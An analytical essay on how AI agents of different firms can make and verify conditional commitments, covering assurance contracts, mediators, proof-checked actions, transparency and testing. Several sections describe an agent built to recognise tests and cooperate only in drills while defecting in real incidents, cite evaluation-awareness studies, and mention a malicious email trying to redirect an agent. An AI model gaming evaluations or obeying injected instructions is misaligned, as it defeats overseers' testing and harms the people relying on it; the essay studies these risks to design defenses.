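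The mechanism works partly because players can make offers without risk. Suppose three players invest and two hold out. The holdouts have 28 points each, and either can safely switch to "I will invest if all four others do". The switch changes nothing unless the other holdout does the same, in which case everyone invests and both holdouts gain 2 points. Reischmann and Oechssler call a message "unexploitable" if sending it can never lead a player to contribute and end up worse off than before. They prove that if players switch only to unexploitable messages that don't make them immediately worse off, the only stable outcomes are those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the 2015 data, only about half of the messages were unexploitable, but all 14 groups that settled on an outcome settled on one of this kind.

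These outcomes can still be unfair. If four players each require three partners and the fifth refuses, the fifth gets 34 points and has no reason to change. An agent cannot benefit from refusing in this way when the task needs every agent. When a task needs only some agents, choosing the largest group can involve more of them than necessary. Suppose that any twelve of twenty network agents could stop a leak by isolating, and that each offers to isolate if eleven others do. The computer would isolate all twenty and cause eight unnecessary outages. For a task like this, it should look for the smallest sufficient group and share out the burden.

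Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos extend the idea to contributions of any size in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*. Players send messages such as "I will contribute x units if the total is y". When players knew one another's values, almost 80 percent of outcomes could not be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off.

Jobst Heitzig, Oechssler and co-authors have proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy, in which countries would commit to emission cuts that depend on the cuts others commit to. They modelled this on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once the member states hold a majority of electoral votes. States that join early give up nothing until the compact takes effect.

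### Handing over the choice, or paying for it

Someone still has to enforce the contract. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators, which remove that need by carrying out a published plan for any player who chooses to delegate. In the second network game, a mediator could isolate both halves if both agents delegate, and keep the delegating agent's half open if only one does. The table shows firm A's payoff.

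| A's choice | B delegates | B waits | B isolates on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Isolate | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Delegating is weakly dominant, so A should delegate whatever it expects of B. Delegating requires A's firm to give the mediator control of its routers. The final column shows that the mediator exploits a partner that isolates unconditionally. In the first network game, where both firms care about the overall result, the same plan would yield 0 when 10 was possible. A mediator for a shared duty should therefore isolate A's half whenever it has good reason to think B will isolate the other half.

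Agents can also keep control of their own actions and agree on payments that depend on what each one does. *Get It in Writing* (2022), an early paper on the subject by Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proposed this for agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between the agents depending on what they do, and the contract binds them if the others accept. The paper proves that rational agents will end up maximising their total reward if they can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is wide enough.

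In the second network game, the firms could agree that an agent that waits while the other isolates pays the other firm 2.5. If its partner isolates, an agent then gets 3 by isolating and 2.5 by waiting. If its partner waits, it gets 2.5 by isolating and 1 by waiting. Unlike a fine for the same conduct, the payment compensates an agent that isolates alone, so neither agent has to guess what the other will do.

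Later results with language models are encouraging. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts and mediators were the two most effective arrangements. But the researchers' software carried out the agreements perfectly, and agents that work for different firms would need another way to enforce them.

### Proof before each action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose software that checks each action against a contract before allowing it. They argue that text cannot make an agent comply, and that compensation afterwards cannot undo every harm. In their system, the agent runs inside the "Airlock", an isolated environment whose software both parties can inspect. The agent can affect the outside world only by requesting actions from the Airlock, and each request must include a formal proof that the action complies with the contract.

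In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and both parties agree to accept its ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee.

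The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. No rating exists for this hotel, so the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock refuses it. The rating then comes back as 5, and asking again returns the same number. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock refuses this request too. Neither request has a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the malicious email. Once the hotels and the visa are in place, the agent proves this and receives the fee without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

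The Airlock determines what the agent must prove from a model of each tool, which lists the states that an action could lead to. For instance, a payment tool's model would include possible fees. The proof must show that all of these states satisfy the contract, in every situation consistent with what the agent can see. It must also show that the model lists at least one state. Otherwise, the agent could prove that an action is safe when the model doesn't cover it, since "every listed state is safe" is automatically true of an empty list.

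Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold at every moment for any agent, even a malicious one. The agent has to find the proofs, which may be hard, but checking them is comparatively easy. The parties must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools, but they no longer need to trust the agent or each other.

The proofs concern what the tools report, and the same report can come from different situations. If a router reports that it has closed but still passes traffic, an agent could prove that it had isolated its half and collect the fee while the records kept leaking. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of these reports as a separate set of assumptions and want a named party to be responsible for each one.

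Checking requests can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but an agent that fails to contribute to a joint obligation may make no request at all. The travel contract deals with inaction by withholding the fee, which doesn't get the trip booked. The Airlock also has a control routine that can act without the agent. A network contract could be set to start only once both firms had handed over access to their routers, and the control routine could then isolate both halves at 14:05. The Airlock would then be a mediator whose plan both firms could verify. Ciliberto and colleagues have developed the system only for one agent under one contract, so this use would require extending it.

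### Getting the contract written and signed

Someone has to write the terms of each of these arrangements. In the simplest case, that person does little more than count pledges and return money, as Bagnoli and Lipman's collector does. But a contract for the network must define isolation, name the firms and set the deadline before anyone knows what the incident will look like. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms, and suggest reviewed templates for common tasks.

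Enforcement also needs an institution. Tabarrok assumes that the entrepreneur will pay if the contract fails, as a lottery pays its winners. That is reasonable where courts work and the entrepreneur has money. It is less reasonable when two software agents make an agreement, because agents are generally not legal persons that a court could hold to it. Their firms can solve this by signing an agreement in advance or by placing deposits with a third party they both trust.

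A more fundamental objection is that signing may itself be a joint obligation. If a contract needs ten signatures, no firm can bring it into force alone, and each may wait for the rest. Pinkert points out that the two factory owners could face their original problem again when deciding whether to discuss a plan. If starting a discussion has a cost and neither would join one the other started, each again does best by doing nothing.

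A failure payment answers this objection well when every signature is necessary. Signing is then worthwhile even for a firm that expects everyone else to refuse, so no firm has to wait for another. The remaining problem is to find one party to offer the contract, which it can do without help. A regulator or an insurer could have an individual duty to do so. The answer is weaker when fewer signatures are enough, since firms then have a reason to let others sign. It also fails if the organiser cannot afford the payments, because firms will not expect to be paid.

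### Signing for the money

Suppose that agent A signs only to collect the failure payment, and that the contract then makes it isolate its half. The leak stops, and the customers get what they were owed. But on Aas's view, each member must be ready to contribute, and A may not be. A resembles the tow-truck driver in his example, who is on strike and hands over the keys only to avoid being fired. Pinkert requires even more, that agents act rightly for the right reasons.

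A defender of contracts can reply that signing is often what readiness requires. Aas expects members to signal their willingness and help to organise, and a conditional pledge does both. Pinkert himself suggests such a pledge for the arms dealer. An agent can also sign for good reasons and still accept the payment. In the experiment with early bonuses, people kept contributing after the bonus had expired, so the money had not replaced their other reasons for giving. But they still wanted the project, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that cares only about the payment.

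The payment in Tabarrok's contract makes signatures less informative. When signing costs something and brings no reward, a firm that signs shows that it wants the joint action and thinks it likely enough to happen. When a firm gains from signing whatever happens, indifferent firms sign too. The contract is most effective when others can't infer a signer's motives from the signature.

An agent's reason for signing matters when an incident falls outside the contract. Suppose A and B isolate their halves as agreed, and then the records start to leak through the third firm's backup line. An agent that wanted to protect the customers would call the third firm or propose a new agreement, but an agent that signed for the money would do nothing more, because it has already done everything it promised.

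## Can a conditional disposition be verified?

A contract binds an agent only in the incidents that its drafters foresaw. In any other incident, each firm depends on what the other firm's agent is disposed to do, and wants evidence of that disposition before its own agent accepts an outage.

Suppose that in all forty of the firms' past incidents, agents A and B each isolated their half of the network. Like a single run, this record fits both a B that contributes only if A does and a B that contributes regardless of what A does. It also fits a B that contributes until a leak is big enough to make free-riding worthwhile. Forty more incidents of the same kind would not distinguish these agents, because they behave differently only in situations that have not occurred. The firms can stage some of those situations in drills, or they can try to look inside the agent. Whether either method is worth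 using depends on what B's firm could change without A's firm noticing.

### Deviations that nobody can see

Tennenholtz's programs read each other's full text. Duclaux and colleagues study the more realistic case of partial transparency, in which each program receives only a list of the programs its partner might be, with a probability for each. This list is the program's belief about its partner, and a "transparency map" determines which belief each possible partner produces. Under full transparency, the belief puts all the probability on the partner's actual program. With no transparency, every partner produces the same belief.

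A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always make its program take any action by substituting another program that produces the same belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which neither player picks its program at random have exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. Conditional programs therefore add no equilibrium outcomes of this kind.

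The second network game, where each firm counts only its own costs, shows why. Suppose the firms let each other see only the results of drills, and that in some equilibrium both agents isolate and each firm gets 3. B's firm could install an agent that behaves identically in drills but waits in a real leak. A's program receives the same belief as before, so it still isolates, and B's firm gets 5 instead of 3, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

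The proof applies this reasoning to any game. An undetectable swap leaves the partner's action unchanged, so in equilibrium each player's action must be a best reply to the partner's action, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, because the players can submit programs that ignore what they learn and take the equilibrium actions. In the second network game, both agents waiting is the only outcome left.

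One opaque agent is enough to cause this. Suppose A's program is fully readable and only B's firm can deviate undetectably. The argument still applies to B, so B waits. A's firm then gets 0 if A isolates and at least 1 if A waits, so A waits too. A's firm gains nothing by making its agent readable unless B's firm does something similar.

The theorem matters less in the first network game, where both firms care about the overall result. It is already an equilibrium there for both agents to isolate, and B's firm has no reason to install an agent that secretly waits, since this would cut the result from 10 to 0. Cooperation does not depend on detecting such an agent, though better information about B could still help A predict what B will do.

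The theorem also applies only if every program a player might submit has an undetectable substitute. That condition fails if the firms can recognise even one agent with certainty, so they don't have to make every possible agent transparent. They could agree to use the recognisable agent and program it to wait whenever it meets anything else, as Tennenholtz's text matcher does.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

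To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs that played a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received a belief about its partner's identity that favoured the actual partner but also gave some probability to similar programs. In one set of simulations, programs counted as similar if they acted alike towards most partners, and in the other if their code was alike. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the belief removed.

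Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its partner being one it would cooperate with under certainty. Duclaux and colleagues call the required probability the program's caution. It is a numerical version of Aas's "sufficiently certain". The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Transparency needed, similar conduct | Transparency needed, similar code |
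| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With caution at 0.8, beliefs based on conduct and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which better-scoring programs spread reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always settled on mutual defection, though in three narrow ranges they cycled without settling.

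Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Firms that cannot fully reveal their agents therefore have to accept some risk of contributing alone, and the more risk they accept, the less transparency they need. The particular numbers will not carry over to real agents, because each program chose among eight known possibilities, whereas nobody has a list of all the agents that another firm might run. Some of the outcomes also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but the single thresholds disappeared.

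### What clean tests can establish

A firm that cannot read its partner's agent can still test it. Suppose that the agent fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the tester can put the failure rate below about 1 percent, and after 1,000, below about 0.3 percent.

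Testing a conditional disposition requires two sets of trials, one in which the partner will contribute and one in which it won't. If an agent passes 1,000 trials of each kind, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 0.3 percent for each kind separately, or about 0.37 percent if both bounds must hold together. The trials must also be independent, because a thousand runs of one drill are good evidence about that drill but much weaker evidence about other incidents.

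Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of containing it, and bounding its rate at one in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations in which it never occurred.

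The larger problem is that the bound covers only situations like the trials. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can deviate undetectably on every input outside a set of tests, so testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell real use from a test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish the two. Given complete records of runs, the model labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations.

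Suppose B's firm built an agent that used this classifier, isolating when it detected a test and waiting otherwise. It would fail at most 1.1 percent of traditional tests and about 95 percent of real incidents. At a failure rate of 1.1 percent, it would have a one in three chance of passing all of 100 tests. If the classifier recognised every test, the agent could pass a thousand, and A's firm would calculate a bound of 0.3 percent on its failure rate.

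An agent in the middle of an incident has less information than a classifier with the complete record, and some tests are harder to spot. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts from a broad collection into tests and real conversations. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as upper estimates of what models notice unprompted, although they could not rule out that a model hides what it knows.

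A model can also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1 percent between the two kinds of setting. This is somewhat reassuring about models that nobody has trained to cheat, but much less so in the second network game, where B's firm can deliberately build an agent that cheats only in real leaks and gains 2 from it.

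More realistic tests help. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. In these simulations, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. When the frequency of a kind of misconduct later changed by at least half, the simulations had predicted the direction 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a standard set of difficult prompts. However, they badly underestimated one fault, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted.

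The firms could do the same with records of past incidents by replaying each one up to 14:03 and letting the candidate agent make the next move. This would require simulating the routers and the other agent. Williams and colleagues had some success with this in coding work, where a model trying to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time. But they had about 120,000 recorded coding sessions, whereas two firms may have forty incidents, none with a partner that waited. A's firm would also have to persuade B's firm to share its records. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations instead of the company's own, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, up from 1.75.

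### Reading code, weights and reasoning

Inspection could in principle reveal what an agent would do in situations that no test has covered. For ordinary code, however, Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property such as "contributes whenever its partner would". Lin and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to settle for approximate reading. Particular programs can still be easy to check, and firms can choose to write such programs. The program DUPOC contributes only if it finds a proof that its partner will, and otherwise it waits.

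Researchers can read certain facts from a neural network's internal activity while it runs, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Li and colleagues report that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 on their scale. They also describe work in which researchers changed a model's behavior on safety questions by suppressing or amplifying its internal signal for "this is a test". A tester with access to the weights could suppress this signal and run the drills again.

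None of these studies tried to read a conditional disposition from a model's internals. Detecting that a model has noticed a test is much easier than detecting that it would isolate its half of a network if its partner would do the same. Duclaux and colleagues expect tools for reading models' internals to eventually help agents reason about one another, but their results concern short programs.

A model's visible reasoning does not show everything that produces its behaviour, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not treat a model's failure to mention that it is being tested as evidence that it is unaware of the test. The reasoning still has some value. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations to predict how often models would misbehave, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, though the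 difference could be due to chance.

### Proof of which model is running

All this evidence concerns a particular agent, and B's firm might test one agent and deploy another. Two technologies address this.

In hardware attestation, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. A's firm checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed version. The firm has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. Attestation adds little to the cost of running the model.

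A cryptographic proof of inference does not rely on trusted hardware. B's firm first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those weights, given that input, yield that output. This takes far more computation than using trusted hardware, because the proof has to cover all the arithmetic in the run, which is a vast amount for a large model. Checking a proof takes much less work than producing it, but an agent with three minutes to respond to a leak may not have time to produce one, so for now such proofs are better suited to settling disputes after an incident.

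However, a valid fingerprint establishes only that B runs the file the firms agreed on, not what that file will do when A waits. If the model behaves differently in drills and in real leaks, the attested copy will too. The fingerprint also has to cover more than the weights, because B's firm could leave the model untouched and add "never accept an outage" to its instructions, or feed it false reports about A. Even a legitimate security update changes the fingerprint, so a changed fingerprint doesn't by itself show fraud.

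Even so, attestation prevents the easiest way to cheat, which is to swap the agent after the tests. It can also provide the kind of agent that the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues requires, one that no imitation can pass for. Suppose that both firms examine one agent together, attest that each is running it with the agreed instructions, and have each copy wait if the other's fingerprint doesn't match. Neither firm can then change its agent without the other finding out. They may still have misjudged the agent, but unless one of them planted a hidden fault in it, the error is as likely to hurt one firm as the other.

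### Checking acts instead of agents

The checks in Proof-Carrying Contracts, which block any action that lacks a proof of compliance, avoid most of these difficulties. Ciliberto and colleagues say that their system never inspects the agent's internals. A's firm doesn't need to test B's agent, read its weights or know which model it is, and B's firm can replace the model without asking anyone. The firms have to verify the checking system instead, but one verification covers every later agent. Attestation works well here because the checker is a small, open program, so a firm that confirms its fingerprint has a good idea of how it will behave.

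Such checks cannot make an idle agent act, so they enforce only the "only if" half of a rule like "isolate if and only if B has signed". The "if" half still needs the control routine or a penalty for inaction. With both halves enforced, the firms no longer depend on the agent's disposition in the incidents that the contract covers, but they have learned nothing about its disposition in other incidents.

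### The cost of disclosure

Most of this evidence requires a firm to reveal something. Agent A's code might list routers that still lack a security patch, and its weights may be very valuable to a competitor. Deciding whether to reveal such information can itself become a prisoner's dilemma. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models firms that could warn one another about security problems. In the simplest version, a firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that discloses and loses a fixed amount if it discloses anything itself. So no firm discloses, although all would be better off if everyone did.

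*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a case where the harm comes from what the other side does with the information. Two countries are close to war over territory, and the first offers to divide it. The offer may be too low if the second has a strong army. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also find its weak point, which the first country could then attack. A strong country therefore refuses inspection, even though it could prove its strength, and the two go to war if the first country thinks a strong army unlikely enough.

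DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each side submits a device that reveals its private information only if the other side's device will reveal in return and then carry out an agreed plan. Otherwise, the device keeps the information hidden and punishes the other side. The first country could then learn where the weak point is only by committing not to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others tried to hold its payoff down. They assume that a side can withhold its private information but cannot fake it.

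To avoid requiring identical devices, they also write a program that, with a small probability ε, discloses and cooperates without checking, as Oesterheld's simulating program does. A program that cheats can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game. In the second network game, where the highest payoff is 5, that is about 0.10 when ε is 0.01. The programs must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are. Otherwise, a program could cooperate whenever another program was simulating it and defect when the result counted, which is the problem of test awareness again.

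Two practical obstacles remain. A firm has to show that its agent runs the code it discloses, and the other side may learn private information from that code before deciding whether to disclose its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules. They also describe a secure box in which copies of both agents read each other's full code. The copies report only what the devices decided, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything a device refused to reveal.

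The box reduces much of the problem to checking identity, which the firms can do through attestation. They need to confirm that the box runs the agreed software and that the copies inside match the agents outside, but they don't need to publish their code. The copies still have to understand what they read, though, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents built on separately trained neural networks could do so unless their developers had planned for it. In 2023, they wrote that no existing AI system or human institution was as transparent as their scheme requires.

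### What each approach would have to verify

How hard it is to verify a conditional disposition depends heavily on how the disposition is specified. A duty to be ready is the hardest to check, because whether an agent meets it depends on what the agent would do. The contracts are easier, because a checker can mostly examine signatures and software instead of the agent.

| Approach | What someone would have to verify | Most useful evidence |
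| --- | --- | --- |
| Readiness rule | The agent would contribute if sure enough of the others, and would help to organise until then | Realistic tests with willing and unwilling partners |
| Regan's procedure P | How the agent identified its partners, checked their reasoning and chose the plan | Readable code, since a log of acts is not enough |
| Unconditional duty | The agent keeps to the rule when others break it | Tests in which other agents cheat, or controls that make a violation impossible |
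| Text matcher | The text that the partner disclosed is the program that will act | Attestation |
| DUPOC | The same, and that the proof system proves only true statements | Attestation and a computer-checked proof |
| Simulating program | The simulated partner behaves as the real one will, and cannot tell that it is in a simulation | Attestation of the program and its inputs |
| Language model with a written rule | The rule is in the agent's instructions, and the agent follows it when doing so is costly | Attestation that covers the instructions, and realistic tests |
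| Language model with a trained disposition | The disposition itself, with no text to compare it with | Realistic tests, and probes if the weights are available |
| Assurance contract | Enough parties have signed, and someone will enforce the pledges | Signatures and deposits |
| Proof-checked acts | The checker is the agreed one, the tools report accurately, and the terms cover the case | Attestation of the checker, and review of the tools and terms |

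## How conditional contributors can be exploited

Gaps in verification matter most when someone profits from them. One agent exploits another when it leads the other to contribute, or relies on it to, and takes the benefit without contributing itself. A firm can gain from this in the second network game, where each firm counts only its own costs. Both firms get 3 if both agents isolate and 1 if both wait, but if A isolates alone, A's firm gets 0 and B's firm gets 5. So if A contributes only on some condition, B's firm gains by making the condition appear to hold while B waits.

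### Faking the trigger

Stated willingness to cooperate is the easiest trigger to fake. Suppose A isolates its half whenever B sends the message "I will isolate if you do". B's firm wants A to isolate whatever B does, because A's isolating raises the firm's payoff from 0 to 3 if B isolates and from 1 to 5 if B waits. Honest and dishonest agents will therefore send the same message, and A learns nothing from it. The message becomes informative if a dishonest sender loses more by sending it, for example because B's firm puts down a deposit of more than 2 and forfeits it if B waits while A isolates.

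An agent can also pretend to be unable to help. Aas excuses a member who is ready to act but cannot, like the soldier whose gun jams, so B might report that its router ignored the shutdown command. With two agents, B's firm gains nothing from the lie, because A then keeps its own half open and both firms get 1. A firm can gain when another agent can replace its own. Suppose that any twelve of twenty agents can stop a leak, that stopping it is worth 7 to every firm, and that isolating costs 5. A firm whose agent takes part gains 2, while a firm whose agent feigns a fault gains 7 if a spare agent replaces it. If willing agents must make up for missing contributions, as Finley assumes, the burden moves to the agents that take their duty most seriously. The group could charge every excused firm 5 to pay for its replacement. This removes the profit from lying, and a firm with a real fault ends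 up no worse off than if its agent had contributed.

Other members stay out because they expect the rest to reach the threshold without them. Some firms would do this in the repair that any six of the ten could carry out. A firm can improve its odds of benefiting without contributing by publicly and irrevocably refusing before the others decide. Once four firms have refused, each of the remaining six has to sign or lose the repair. If they sign, the six gain $20 each and the four that refused gain $100 each. But if a fifth firm refuses at the same moment, no firm gains anything.

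A firm can exploit the readiness rule without lying. The rule lets a member hold back until it is "sufficiently certain" of the others, and each firm sets that threshold for its own agent. If A needs to be 60 percent certain and B needs to be 99.9 percent certain, A will isolate in some incidents while B waits. Each time, B follows the rule and its firm collects 5. To catch this, an auditor has to check both that B obeys its threshold and that the threshold is reasonable given what B's firm would lose by acting alone.

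### How accurate detection has to be

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that even a self-interested agent should become a "constrained maximiser", which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and otherwise pursues its own interest. Macintosh (1991) explains the argument in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, using payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If agents can see each other's dispositions, a constrained maximiser gets 3 when it meets another, whereas a defector gets only 2. The constrained maximiser loses nothing to defectors, because it recognises them and defects too.

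Real agents make mistakes about one another. To see how many mistakes a conditional contributor can tolerate in the second network game, suppose that a share r of agents contribute conditionally and the rest never contribute. Agents meet in random pairs. Each classifies its partner correctly with probability d, independently of how its partner classifies it, and a conditional contributor isolates if it classifies its partner as another conditional contributor.

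When two conditional contributors meet, both may be right, one may be wrong, or both may be wrong. Each firm's expected payoff is

3d² + 5d(1 − d) + 0 × d(1 − d) + (1 − d)² = 1 + 3d − d².

Against an agent that never contributes, a conditional contributor gets 1 if it classifies its partner correctly and 0 otherwise, so it expects d. The agent that never contributes gets 5 when a conditional contributor misjudges it and 1 in every other case, so it expects 1 + 4r(1 − d) overall. Comparing the two averages, a conditional contributor does better when

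rd(3 − d) > (1 + 3r)(1 − d).

The left side is what conditional contributors gain from one another, relative to the case where everyone waits. The right side is what they lose by being fooled plus what the others gain by fooling them.

| Share of agents that contribute conditionally | Accuracy needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 68.3% |
| 10% | 85.9% |
| 1% | 98.1% |

Conditional contributors can prosper with detection only slightly better than chance when they are common, but the first few in a hostile population need nearly perfect detection.

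These figures assume that agents are equally good at recognising both kinds of partner. But an agent that never contributes benefits from being mistaken for a conditional contributor. Suppose half the population contributes conditionally and A recognises 90 percent of them. Contributing conditionally is then the better strategy for A only if A mistakes no more than 38 percent of the other half for conditional contributors. An agent that isolates in every drill and waits only in real leaks would be mistaken for one nearly every time. If non-contributors behave this way, never contributing does better than contributing conditionally, however many conditional contributors there are.

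Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, where one well-meaning agent cooperates and another misreads it and defects. The formula above includes this case. Franssen also objects that the argument may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. AI agents might be rule-followers, but the firms that write their rules are not, and they will revise the rules if others do better. If detection is 80 percent accurate, conditional contributors do better only while they make up more than about 17 percent of agents. Below that share, firms gain by abandoning the policy, which makes it even less attractive to the rest.

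Macintosh argues that once B has seen A's disposition and committed itself, A would do best to drop the disposition and defect. By Gauthier's standard, an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that it is advantageous to have, so A should become a defector. B can foresee this and won't cooperate in the first place. A disposition that A could not drop would solve the problem, but Macintosh replies that A would then be cooperating because a mechanism forced it to, not because cooperating was rational. This is a serious objection to a theory of rationality but a much weaker one to a software design, where A's firm only has to make sure that nobody can change the agent between B's inspection and the moment when both act.

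### Strict agents against tolerant ones

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson wrote agents of this kind as programs and entered them in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The moral programs outperformed the amoral ones. But Danielson also found that stricter reciprocators, which cooperate only when the other agent's cooperation depends on it, exploited and displaced more tolerant cooperators.

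Suppose a share u of agents are unconditional contributors, who always isolate. Under the network payoffs, a tolerant conditional contributor isolates alongside them and gets 3, while a strict one waits and gets 5. If the two do equally well against everyone else, the strict agent gets 2u more on average. This advantage lasts as long as there are unconditional contributors left to exploit.

Two of the proof-searching programs fit the same pattern, although neither searches for partners to exploit. DUPOC, which waits unless it proves that its partner will contribute, never contributes alone. Critch and colleagues show that CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it waits only if it proves that its partner will wait. When the two meet, DUPOC waits and CUPOD contributes, so in the second network game DUPOC's firm gets 5 and CUPOD's firm gets 0.

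The proof by Duclaux and colleagues relies on a symmetry. Swapping the words "contribute" and "wait" throughout turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's, and vice versa.

1. The proof system treats the two words alike, so swapping them turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping them in both programs must therefore swap what both programs do.
3. But the swap only makes the two programs change places. This is possible only if one of them contributes and the other waits.
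4. DUPOC never contributes alone, so DUPOC is the one that waits.

CUPOD contributes, but DUPOC cannot find a proof of this within its search limit, because if it did, both would contribute. This result holds for every search limit the two programs share, so giving both more time does not help CUPOD.

If the limit is high enough, a firm choosing between DUPOC and CUPOD does better with DUPOC, whichever one the other firm uses. Against DUPOC, it gets 3 with DUPOC and 0 with CUPOD. Against CUPOD, it gets 5 with DUPOC and 1 with CUPOD, because two copies of CUPOD both wait.

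Duclaux and colleagues note that DUPOC loses its protection under partial transparency, where it sees only a list of possible partners and their probabilities. Suppose its caution is 0.8, and the list assigns probability 0.8 to a program that provably cooperates and 0.2 to one that always waits. DUPOC will contribute, and if its partner is the second program, it will contribute alone.

### Threats and the race to commit

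Being strict protects an agent against free-riders, but a firm can use conditions to extract more than its share. The folk theorem for conditional commitments allows any division that leaves each firm at least 1. Suppose B's firm publishes this program before A's firm chooses one: "If A's program always isolates, isolate in 40 percent of incidents. Otherwise, never isolate." A's firm averages 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 if its program always isolates and gets 1 if it does not, so it chooses a program that always isolates. B's firm then averages 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.2. Because B isolates in only 40 percent of incidents, the leak slows instead of stopping in the other 60 percent.

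A's firm would have done the same if it had been first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences can get caught in this kind of race. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, whoever created the situation. So each wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. The order in which they learn about each other matters, not clock time. If each firm publishes the demanding program without knowing about the other's, neither agent always isolates, so both wait and each firm gets 1.

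Agents can end up fighting even if they only want to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each commit to punishing bullies severely, but they have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is, so each judges the other to be a bully and they fight. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems can fail to foresee this, because the advantage of being early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people cannot rewrite themselves to guarantee that they will carry out a threat.

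Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. Two firms that deal with each other every month, under laws that limit what they can threaten, are probably not the worst case. They also have a reason to resist, because a reputation for giving in would be bad for business. Still, nobody has a clean solution. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, suggested that an agent could avoid simulating the other agent until after making its own commitment. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the proposal might stop slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster.

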